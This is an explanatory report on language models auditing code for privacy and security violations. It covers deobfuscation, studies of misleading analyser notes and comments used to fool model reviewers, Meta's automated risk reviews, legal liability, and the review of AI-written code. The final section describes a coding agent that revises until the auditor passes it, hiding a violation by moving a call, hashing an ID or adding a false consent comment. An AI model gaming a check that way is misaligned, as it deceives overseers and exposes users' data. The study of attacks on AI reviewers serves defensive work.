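Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested how well three models could undo the renaming in 51 Java projects. The best set-up identified the replaced names with an F1 of 92%, but no set-up restored the exact original name more than 16.4% of the time overall. An auditor rarely needs the exact name, though. One model gave the name `getResource` to a method originally called `getURL`, which is close enough to follow the code.

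Besides renaming identifiers, obfuscators can rearrange the order in which the code runs, encrypt text such as web addresses and replace ordinary calls with reflection. In Queyrut and colleagues' tests, rearranging the code hurt the models' performance more than encrypting text did. Rearranging can also stop a static analyser from tracing the data. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) cites earlier research in which obfuscation significantly reduced what static security tools detected.

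Language models are rapidly getting better at reading compiled programs. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of this skill, at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors can use existing tools for this work. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes free software that connects coding agents to the programs specialists use to inspect compiled code. *AndroByte* (2025) presents a privacy analysis system in which a model summarises an Android app's compiled code method by method and follows personal data through it. The system needs no list of sinks, the functions through which data can leak, and it reached an F1 of 83% on two collections of test apps.

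Researchers at the security company Intezer went further and had AI agents rebuild working source code for Slack, the workplace chat app, from the shipped program. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the copy ran well enough for them to add a feature. But the agents could not download the code on Slack's servers, so they wrote a substitute based on the app's network traffic and Slack's documentation. An auditor of the payment app would face the same limit, because the marketing department's misuse of the data happens outside the app. The Intezer researchers still recommend that vendors obfuscate their code, because it makes the agents' work harder.

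### When the analyser's notes are wrong

In a hybrid auditor, the static analyser can give the model misleading information. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied how models treat an analyser's notes, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real security flaws. Each pair is a flawed function and its fixed version. For each risky operation in a function, the analyser notes which safety checks protect it and which appear to be missing. A model then reads the function and the notes and judges whether the function is vulnerable.

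Liu and Gao kept the code the same and changed the notes. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Anyone could refute the false notes by reading the function carefully. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies produced 16,572 audits.

False assurances about risky operations made models miss more flawed functions. DeepSeek's chat model detected 75% of the flawed functions when the notes on those operations were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. In a second round with seven other models, detection fell by 13 to 19 points for four of them. Models that already called almost everything vulnerable were affected less.

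False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek's chat model cleared more of the fixed functions after a false alarm (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it. In its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each note in a separate request, however, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

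In a privacy audit, a false assurance might be a note that a consent check guards a call or that a function encrypts an address. Grok could produce such notes, because it inferred encryption from a function's name. A model that received the notes without their low confidence scores might accept them.

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table gives the share of flawed functions that models detected despite false assurances, for the two approaches that looked most promising:

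| Approach | Model | Functions tested | Ordinary notes | New approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | DeepSeek chat | Those used to choose the approach | 64% | 82% |
| Present assurances as claims to verify | DeepSeek chat | New functions | 38% | 45% |
| Check each note in a separate request | DeepSeek chat | New functions | 54% | 66% |
| Check each note in a separate request | Qwen-plus | New functions | 78% | 84% |

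Rewording the assurances seemed to work very well on the functions that Liu and Gao used to choose the approach, but the gain on new functions was small enough to be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the false note didn't help either. Checking the notes in a separate request worked better. That request asks the model to confirm or refute every note, and the audit then receives the confirmed notes and a list of the refuted ones. The 12-point gain for DeepSeek was statistically significant, but the 6-point gain for Qwen-plus was not.

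The 12-point gain from separate checking may overstate the benefit in practice. On the new functions, false assurances had lowered DeepSeek's detection by only about six points compared with true notes, so separate checking raised detection by more than the false notes had lowered it. A list of refuted assurances may itself be a strong hint, because every false assurance in this experiment concerned the operation with the flaw. Real analysers make mistakes about other operations too, and the experiment doesn't measure how often they give false assurances.

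The experiment also tested only security flaws in single functions, mostly of 150 lines or fewer, and included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The general result probably applies to privacy audits too, since a model has the same reason to stop looking once it reads in a note that a safeguard exists, but the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Misleading text in the code itself

Several studies that Liu and Gao review found that misleading text around code can make models approve unsafe code. But Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that misleading comments had no statistically significant effect on any of eight models. Thornton gave each model 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, both without comments and with comments written to hide the flaw. Without comments, the five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6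 and GPT-5.2, found between 89% and 96% of the flaws, and the three open models found between 53% and 72%. The misleading comments changed each model's rate by at most about five points in either direction.

Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, so the model was given the evidence it needed, as in Shen and colleagues' test of variable types. He also wrote his comments once, without adapting them to any model. Privacy auditors may be easier to mislead, because the facts they need are often outside the code they are given. For example, a model can check a comment that denies an SQL injection against the database call below it, but it can't check a comment that the user has already consented if the consent screen is in another repository.

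In Liu and Gao's experiment, models accepted assurances even though the function they were given disproved those assurances. Models may give more weight to notes from an analysis tool than to comments from the programmer whose code they are auditing, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

### What the defences cost

One defence is to judge the code apart from its comments. Liu and Gao cite research in which this worked better than telling the model to distrust the comments. But comments can contain useful information. When Thornton removed them, the detection rate of DeepSeek's model fell from 93% to 89%. He concludes that removal hurts weaker models, but the model also scored 89% on code that had no comments to begin with, and the difference between 93% and 89% was not statistically significant in his own test.

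Removing comments before an audit can discard information needed to apply privacy rules that depend on purpose, because a comment such as "for fraud checks only" may be the only statement of purpose in the code. A company could instead have the model describe what the code does without the comments, then compare that description with the comments and send any conflict to a person. Auditing with and without comments and keeping every finding raised Thornton's average detection rate to 96.1%, but it doubles the cost and probably adds false alarms, which he did not count.

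An auditor can also replace the names in the code with placeholders, but this reduces accuracy more. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether a description matched a function, replacing the names lowered the model's accuracy from 88% to 80%.

Checking assurances as strictly as warnings takes about twice as many requests to the model, though the extra ones are short. DeepSeek's model wrongly rejected only 2% of the true assurances, but 45% of the analyser's true warnings about missing safeguards. A company that uses a model to check both should therefore be wary of letting it delete warnings.

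Thornton got his best result, 96.9%, by giving the models a static analyser's alarms to verify. His test favoured this defence, because he had confirmed that static analysers could detect every flaw in the test. In Liu and Gao's experiment, true notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

The remaining defence is to audit the built program and its network traffic. Compiled code contains no comments, and it shows what the company shipped, which may differ from the source it handed over. Traffic reveals where data goes even if the auditor cannot follow the code that sends it. But capturing traffic requires running the app, and any test run reaches only part of its code. The app may also encrypt or hash an identifier before sending it, so the auditor sees a transmission but not its contents.

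A company can inspect its source code, the built program and its own servers, so an employee who disguises a violation from colleagues has to get past checks on all three. A regulator investigating a company may have only the app and its traffic, unless it can compel the company to open its servers.

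## Who uses automated compliance review, and who answers for its errors?

Before a large company launches a new feature, it has to decide whether the feature complies with privacy law and company policy. Meta now gives much of this work to automated systems. Outside researchers also use automated tools to check whether apps do what their developers declare. The law holds a company responsible for the result, whichever tool it uses.

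### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, reviewers at Meta assessed new features for risks to privacy and minors and for the spread of false content, and no update could go out to billions of users without their approval. According to internal documents obtained by Allyn and Bond (2025) for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements to meet. The team would then confirm that it had met them. People would still review a project if it involved new risks or if the team asked them to, but not by default.

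This system reviewed a team's description of its project, not the code. Suppose the payment app's marketing department wants to reuse device IDs that the fraud team collected, and answers truthfully that its feature collects no new data. Unless the questionnaire also covers why the IDs were originally collected, the system could apply every rule correctly and still approve a breach of purpose limitation.

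Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents also showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the coverage in a discussion with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He explained that people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and that software applies them and passes anything they don't cover to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions. The two accounts therefore differ less than they seem to, because even in Sherman's description the software determines which projects a person looks at.

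An anonymous former Meta executive told Allyn and Bond that launching more products faster with "less rigorous scrutiny" would increase risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried about incentives. Most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger thought automation could streamline reviews up to a point, but said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

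In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit its decisions later, but people would still review high-risk or novel products. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the quoted parts of Meta's memo mention automation but not AI. It adds that the affected teams seem to be the ones responsible for complying with Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

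By March 2026 the system did more than process questionnaires. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that it fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply, and flags "coding gaps" while developers are still writing the code. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its work.

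Protti's article doesn't cover how the system examines code, how often it errs, or what share of decisions experts check before launch. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, so even a 1% error rate would mean hundreds of wrong decisions.

### How WhatsApp reuses earlier reviews

WhatsApp has a tool that starts from the code itself. According to *WhatsCode*, a developer pastes a link to a file or a few lines, and the tool looks for relevant privacy reviews in three ways:

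- It checks whether a past change to the code is linked to a review.
- It traces the file to its project, the project to a feature, and the feature to its review.
- It searches by meaning for similar content.

Llama, a language model made by Meta, then receives the code and the reviews. It summarises whether an earlier decision applies and links to evidence the developer can reuse.

WhatsApp evaluated this tool only through its employees' comments. The employees were enthusiastic, although one reported that the tool had made an over-broad statement, and its developers adjusted the answer templates. Nobody appears to have measured how often it finds the right review or wrongly treats one as applicable. Wrongly applying a review is the more dangerous mistake, because an approval to read a device ID for fraud checks is a poor precedent for reading it for advertising. The collection contains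 only approved reviews, so a developer would not learn from it that reviewers had rejected a similar project.

The measured gains come from a separate WhatsApp tool, which matches written privacy requirements to existing code checks. Teams often phrase the same requirement differently. For example, "do not log a pair of numbers" and "do not log sender and receiver numbers" need the same check. A language model proposes the matches and people review them. The 290 accepted code changes added 1,535 matches and raised the share of requirements with an automated check from 15% to 53%. Reviewers accepted 108 of those changes without edits, and people revised the rest. The 53% doesn't measure how many violations the checks catch.

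Human review works less well when it is unclear who is responsible. Some WhatsApp reviewers accepted AI-generated changes as harmless and assumed they were not liable, even when the description made clear that the change had an effect. Others assumed they would be liable for everything that followed. Assigning a specific team also seemed to help. A dedicated team accepted 83% of the AI's fixes for one kind of routine coding problem, while code owners across the company accepted 31% of the fixes for another kind and often ignored them. *WhatsCode* recommends that reviewers take ownership of the AI-generated code they approve.

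### Auditing apps from outside

Outsiders rarely have an app's source code, so they compare the built app with its developer's public statements, as PriAgent did for 300 Android apps. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the data types mentioned in the privacy policies of 7,770 popular Android games, then compared them with the developers' data-safety declarations on Google Play. Many developers use the same policy for several games, so there were 3,400 comparisons, one for each distinct policy. About 53% of these policies disagreed with the declaration.

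Most of the disagreement arises because policies mention more data types than declarations do. On average, a policy covered 82% of the data types that the declaration listed as collected, but the declaration covered only 24% of those in the policy. Some developers probably write broad policies to protect themselves. Others write almost no policy. For example, the policy link for one game with more than 50 million downloads led to a Google guideline.

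Silva and colleagues also examined the packages of about 5,000 games. They looked at the permissions each game requests and the sensitive methods its compiled code refers to:

| Data type | Games with evidence of access | Acknowledged in privacy policies |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 98.3% | 64.1% |
| Financial information | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| User accounts | 58.7% | 44.5% |

Fewer than 40% of the data-safety declarations acknowledged any of these three types. But a game's code can refer to a method that the game never runs, and it seems unlikely that nearly every game reads the player's location. Google's form also doesn't require developers to declare data that stays on the phone. The table is therefore useful for deciding where to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many games broke a rule.

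In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured what data apps send. They ran 2,611 apps from the Spanish Google Play Store on real phones, leaving each one idle for two minutes and then tapping at random for three. They decrypted the network traffic and searched it for known values from the phone, such as its advertising ID. A language model listed the data types that each privacy policy mentioned.

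Of the 2,187 apps with a valid policy, 22.5% sent at least one kind of data that the policy left out. The rate was 49.5% for public-sector apps and 15.1% for popular commercial ones. Nearly all the public-sector policies were in Spanish, so an audit limited to English would have missed most of the problem. However, the phone's model and software build number made up more than 95% of the undeclared items. These details can help recognise a device, but omitting them is much less serious than omitting location data, which only 0.5% of the apps did.

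The two studies differ widely on how accurate Google Play's declarations are. In the Spanish study, Moran and colleagues found that only 7.7% of apps with a declaration sent data it omitted. Their five-minute test runs would miss anything behind a login or on a rarely used screen, and they covered fewer types of data. Silva and colleagues' method, on the other hand, counts code that may never run. The true rate of undeclared collection is probably somewhere between the two studies' figures. Moran and colleagues also granted every permission in advance to keep consent requests from interrupting the test, so they could not detect an app that ignores a refusal.

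App stores also run automated checks. Since May 2024, Apple has rejected new apps and updates that use certain system functions without declaring an approved reason, because companies can misuse those functions to identify a device. The check does not establish whether the declared reason is true. Google said that AI assisted more than 92% of its human reviews of harmful apps in 2024.

In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, released a free tool that helps them inspect websites. The tool uses fixed rules to record evidence such as cookies. No privacy regulator appears to have announced that it audits apps' code with a language model. Silva and colleagues note that enforcement usually begins with a user's complaint.

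### What a clean report is worth in law

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to prove its own compliance, and Article 24 requires it to take suitable measures to do so and update them when necessary. A clean report can help demonstrate compliance, but the GDPR doesn't treat any report as conclusive. Even an official certificate is only one "element" of the evidence under Article 24, and under Article 42 it does not reduce the controller's responsibility.

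In a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's highest court similarly ruled in December 2023 that the data controller must prove its security was appropriate, and that an expert's report is not always sufficient proof. Courts are unlikely to give an automated report more weight.

A clean report may reduce a fine, because Article 83 of the GDPR requires regulators to consider whether a company was negligent and what safeguards it had. A company that tested its auditor's recall and checked samples by hand has a much better argument than one that only kept the reports. Ignoring a warning from the auditor would count against the company. If the company bought the auditor from a vendor, the company's users and the regulator can still pursue the company, which may be able to recover some of the cost from the vendor if their contract allows it.

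Meta operates under an unusually detailed order in the United States. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy settlement, and according to the FTC, a federal judge entered the new settlement in April 2020. Hunton explains that the order forbids Meta to introduce or change a product, service or practice until it has reviewed the effect on privacy and written down the result. This requirement doesn't specify whether a person must do the review, so automating it doesn't obviously breach the order, although a review that overlooks the real risks might.

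The order also requires Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the company's compliance officers to certify separately that Meta complies. The FTC (2019) warned that they could face civil and criminal penalties for false certifications. An outside assessor approved by the FTC examines the privacy programme every two years. According to JD Supra, the assessor may not base its conclusions on what management asserts. An FTC fact sheet adds that the assessor must brief an independent committee of Meta's board every quarter without management present. Meta therefore can't satisfy the assessor just by handing over reports of no violations from its own system.

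The assessor's first report found "meaningful progress" but also gaps and weaknesses that required substantial additional work, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the order and proposed stricter terms, including a ban on launching new products until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta is contesting the FTC's power to change the order. An appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In April 2026 the government asked the lower court to reject the challenge, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

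A company also answers for what it tells the public about its audits. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about subjects including data privacy and an outside investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case wasn't about automated review, but a court can test a company's public claim of a clean report in the same way.

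California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, are the most explicit about who may act as an auditor. They require larger businesses to assess the risks before they sell personal data, share it for targeted advertising or process sensitive data. Software can draft the assessment, but a person must approve it. The business must record who reviewed and approved it, and at least one of those people must have a say in whether the processing goes ahead. An executive must then attest to the state's privacy agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the assessments.

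The regulations also require some businesses to have a yearly cybersecurity audit. The first certifications are due in April 2028 from the businesses with the highest revenue. The auditor must be a "qualified, objective, independent professional", who can be an employee but can't have helped to build or run the security programme under audit. An internal audit team must report to an executive who is not responsible for that programme. The findings may not rest mainly on management's assertions, and the lead auditor must sign a statement confirming this. A language model therefore can't be the auditor. Its reports could serve as evidence, but if the company runs the model as part of its security programme, the auditor must assess the model too.

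An automated audit alone does not satisfy any of these rules. California's cybersecurity audits also cover only security, so an auditor could approve the payment app's encryption without asking why marketing has the fraud team's data.

### Consistent rules or less scrutiny

Protti argues that automated review applies the same standards to every product, catches problems before testing, and keeps up with hundreds of changing data-protection laws. Sherman makes the related point that once people have settled how to handle a routine case, software can apply the answer every time without anyone having to remember it. This argument is strong for rules that leave little to judgement, such as deleting a certain kind of data after 90 days. Under Meta's old process, experts could also spend hours on standard forms instead of harder cases.

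In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, argue that AI can only repeat patterns from its training, so a system that learned from Meta's past approvals would approve similar products and miss new kinds of harm. The claim about AI in general is too strong, since AI agents have found security flaws that their testers had not listed. The worry about past approvals is more convincing, and it applies directly to a tool like WhatsApp's, which searches them for precedents. It applies less to rules that people write in advance, although those can also be too lenient.

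Critics also object that the company sets the policy, decides which risks are acceptable and then approves its own products. This was also true when people did the reviews, but a reviewer could object to a launch, warn colleagues or go to the press. Automation removes some of those reviewers. It may also make a lenient standard easier to detect, but only if the company gives outsiders access so they can read the written rules and test them on thousands of cases.

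The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has published. If Meta's human reviewers missed many violations, a consistent automated system could be an improvement even if it misses some too. Meta could test this by having both review the same changes and comparing their mistakes. It is also unclear how many projects the system wrongly classifies as low-risk, which matters because a person may never review those before launch.

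Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require risk assessments, companies to publish them, and independent experts to examine them. An outside assessor could also pick approved projects at random and have its own experts review them without seeing the automated decision. Meta already has an assessor with access to its records, but the FTC redacted much of the assessor's first report before releasing it, partly on Meta's advice.

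## Can automated auditors police code written by AI?

Many companies now use AI models both to write code and to check it. The argument for automated checking is that coding agents produce changes faster than people can read them, some of those changes break rules, and a model can read every change at an acceptable price. This argument holds only if AI-written code contains enough violations to matter, the auditing model saves people work, and it notices mistakes in code that it or a similar model wrote.

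Little of the evidence is about privacy. Most of it comes from companies that use models to look for all kinds of bugs, and Anthropic, which has published the most, sells an AI code reviewer.

### How much code does AI write?

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Engineers had to approve that code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Other companies probably use AI less. In a survey by Sonar, which makes the SonarQube analyser, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

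The growth in code per engineer varies even more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of coding agents with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers submit for review, by 23%. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic (2026), in an account of rebuilding its version control system, reports that its merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September.

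In the earlier example, 1% of changes break a privacy rule and the auditor's recall is 80%. At 2,500 changes a day, there would be 25 violations and the auditor would miss 5. At 30,000 changes a day, there would be 300 violations and it would miss 60, even if AI wrote code as carefully as people do. To keep misses at 5 a day, its recall would have to rise to 98.3%.

People already review some AI-written code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review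 rate fell below 30%.

### Does AI-written code break more rules?

No published study appears to compare how often people and current models break privacy rules in the same kind of code. The closest evidence is about security, general code quality and one privacy problem unique to models.

The security company Veracode found in 2025 that AI-generated code passed its security checks only 55% of the time, according to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026). Blake gives no figure for human code, and the models tested are now old. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

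Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. This could mean that the code was worse or that people were reading unfamiliar code more carefully. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. In the survey, 40% said they saw more subtly incorrect code than before AI, and 26% said they saw less. Developers reported no significant change in how often code broke the project's conventions, and slightly fewer repeated mistakes.

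In the same study, 24% of developers said that, at least half the time, the author of a change could not explain or justify it, and more developers thought this had become more common than thought it had become rarer. One interviewee described authors who answer that "AI just did this and I left it like that". This matters for privacy because an auditor judging purpose limitation needs to know why the payment app reads a device ID, and if the developer doesn't know, nobody can tell it.

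AI-written code can also come with better evidence of its purpose, because somebody had to ask for it. At Anthropic, a plugin reviews the conversation with the coding agent along with the code, according to Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. A request such as "send the device ID to the marketing database" would give an auditor evidence of purpose that the code usually lacks.

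Models can also put real people's data into code, because they learn from public repositories, some of which contain email addresses, passwords and medical details that people uploaded by mistake. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to write functions that handle personal data, then tests for those functions with realistic inputs. They searched GitHub for each plausible value, and people checked the matches. Out of 6,000 requested tests per model, the OpenAI models produced on average 106 confirmed real values (1.8%) and the DeepSeek models 80 (1.3%).

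These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday programming, because Ge and colleagues designed the prompts to draw out memorised data. The prompts also included fragments of values that earlier runs had exposed, so a model could have copied some of them. Without those fragments, though, the models still reproduced more than half as many real values as with them. The rates may also have missed some real data, because the GitHub search could not confirm values that had since been deleted. The study had no human comparison, and the newest of its five models dates from 2025.

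An auditor would find this kind of violation hard to judge by reading the code, because a real email address looks like an invented one. Only 5% to 7% of the values that a language model accepted as plausible were confirmed to be real data. A company could instead adopt an internal policy that every address in a test must end in `example.com`, a domain reserved for examples. A simple pattern search could enforce that rule, and no one would have to judge whose address it is.

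### What would it cost to audit 10,000 changes a day?

Anthropic sells a service called Code Review, in which several agents read a proposed change together with the surrounding codebase, check their findings and post comments. A review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. At 10,000 changes a day, reviews would cost $150,000 to $250,000 daily, or $55 million to $91 million a year, and about 140 would be running at any moment.

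The table compares this with other ways of checking the same changes. The static analyser's time is Snyk Code's average per application in the security test by Tal and colleagues. The other assumptions are that a computer costs $1 an hour, each change affects two data flows, and a person takes ten minutes per change and costs $100 an hour.

| Auditor | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser, without its licence | 10,000 × 24 seconds of computer time | about $67 |
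| PriAgent's check of flows against a privacy policy | 20,000 flows × $0.16 | $3,200 |
| Person | 10,000 × 10 minutes | about $167,000 |
| Code Review, once per change | 10,000 × $15–25 | $150,000–250,000 |
| Code Review, on four versions of each change | 40,000 × $15–25 | $600,000–1,000,000 |

Reviewing every change once with Code Review therefore costs about as much as ten minutes of an engineer's time. The service looks for many kinds of bugs, so a check against one privacy rule should cost far less, as PriAgent's price suggests. Code Review's advantage over people is that a company can run 140 reviews at once more easily than it can hire the 208 full-time reviewers implied by the human row.

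A company can also use a cheap analyser to select the changes that touch personal data and pay for a model to read only those. If one change in ten touches personal data, Code Review would cost $15,000 to $25,000 a day. But the model would miss any violation in a change that the analyser did not select. Clinton expects the price of each scan to fall but Anthropic's total bill to rise, because the company keeps writing more code.

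### Do model reviewers leave less work for people?

Developers act on many of the comments that models write. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues examined 54,713 AI comments on changes to 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's. At the appliance maker Beko, the figure was 73.8%, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026).

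A resolved comment is not necessarily a corrected fault, because anyone with access can close a discussion without changing the code. Counting resolved comments also misses some advice that developers accepted. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 open discussions in which a developer had replied, and in 114 the developer had accepted the advice. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, often for project-specific reasons that the model had no access to. An auditor would meet the same objection if it reported the `getDeviceId()` call in an app that manages a company's own phones. In 67 of the discussions, the developer said the comment was wrong.

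After Anthropic introduced Code Review internally, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The 1% figure suggests high precision, but an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it. It also doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

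An early trial at Ericsson was less encouraging. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), Ramesh, Bose and colleagues gave nine experienced developers a review tool built on older, small open models for fifteen days. Four said it saved time, and only two used it regularly. Four developers said the poor reviews merely explained the code, three said they focused on irrelevant matters, and two said they were factually wrong.

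Even accurate comments take time to deal with. Anthropic's reviewer found an average of 0.5 problems in changes of fewer than 50 lines and 7.5 in changes of more than 1,000 lines. If all 10,000 daily changes were small, people or their agents would still have 5,000 findings to consider. At three minutes each, the time taken for explained alarms at Tencent, that would be 250 hours of work a day. Large changes are also common. Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 lines at Salesforce, where code volume rose by about 30%.

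In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the most to review are the most likely to try it. Although 82% of respondents had used AI for review, 56% said that keeping up had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Most respondents nevertheless thought that AI had made their own reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

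Among the same developers, 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 47% said this happened more often than before AI, while 19% said less often. AI reviewers may not catch the serious faults that this misses. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

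### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

An AI reviewer could fail on AI-written code in a way that it doesn't on human code. Suppose a coding model wrongly believes that hashing a phone number makes it anonymous, so it writes code that hashes customers' numbers and sends them to an advertiser. If the same model reviews the code, it may hold the same belief and approve the code.

The size of the effect depends on why the coding model makes mistakes. Suppose its code contains 100 violations: 60 slips, such as forgetting a consent check on one of two screens, and 40 misunderstandings of a rule. A reviewer that catches 80% of the slips but only 20% of the misunderstandings finds 48 + 8 = 56 violations. If the company had measured the reviewer's recall on human code, which contains different misunderstandings, it might have expected the reviewer to find 80.

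Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well AI auditors catch privacy violations in AI-written code, or even how well a company's AI reviewer catches bugs in code written by the same model. The best-known figure from a company that uses one model for both jobs comes from Anthropic, which ran its Claude reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic credits its engineers with writing that code, so the test mainly shows how well a model finds people's mistakes. It was also a hard test, because all of those bugs had already got past the company's checks. Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

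Anthropic's evidence that Claude writes working code has a related weakness. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. The user's corrections should help it judge, but if neither the user nor the judge noticed a mistake, the session counted as a success.

Clinton argues, without offering measurements, that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow task and its own memory of past incidents. Narrow tasks probably help, since an agent that looks only for personal data in logs is less likely to overlook it. But the agents apparently all run on Claude, and a separate prompt doesn't remove an error the model learned in training. Kim, Garg and their co-authors also found that models from one company tend to share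 errors.

A company could test whether its auditor misses more violations in code written by its own model. It would collect changes with known violations from that model, another company's model and people, then have the auditor review them all without knowing who wrote each one. If the auditor's recall is 80% on human code and 60% on code from the company's own model, the company should use a different auditor for AI-written changes or add a second one. A static analyser does not rely on the model's assumptions, though it has gaps of its own. Anthropic runs static analysis tools alongside its review agents.

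### What happens when an agent revises until the auditor is satisfied?

A person whose change fails an audit usually finds out what the problem is, but a coding agent can instead revise and resubmit the code many times without anyone watching. Anthropic's review command already has an option to apply its own findings to the code, and Code Review can run again on each new version.

This loop can remove violations before anyone sees them. When an agent finds a new type of bug, Anthropic also updates the written instructions that its coding agents follow, to prevent more bugs of that type. This could work well for privacy rules, since an agent that has read "never write email addresses to a log" may not need correcting. But if the instructions contain a wrong summary of a lawyer's rule, the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it may both follow the wrong version.

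An agent that revises its code until an auditor passes it can also hide violations without removing them. Suppose an auditor reports that a game sends the device ID to an advertiser. The agent could fix this by making the game ask for consent first. It could instead move the call into another file, hash the ID or add a comment saying that the user has already agreed. Any of these three changes might stop the auditor from reporting the flow, and the agent could arrive at them without intending to deceive anyone, by keeping whichever version passes.

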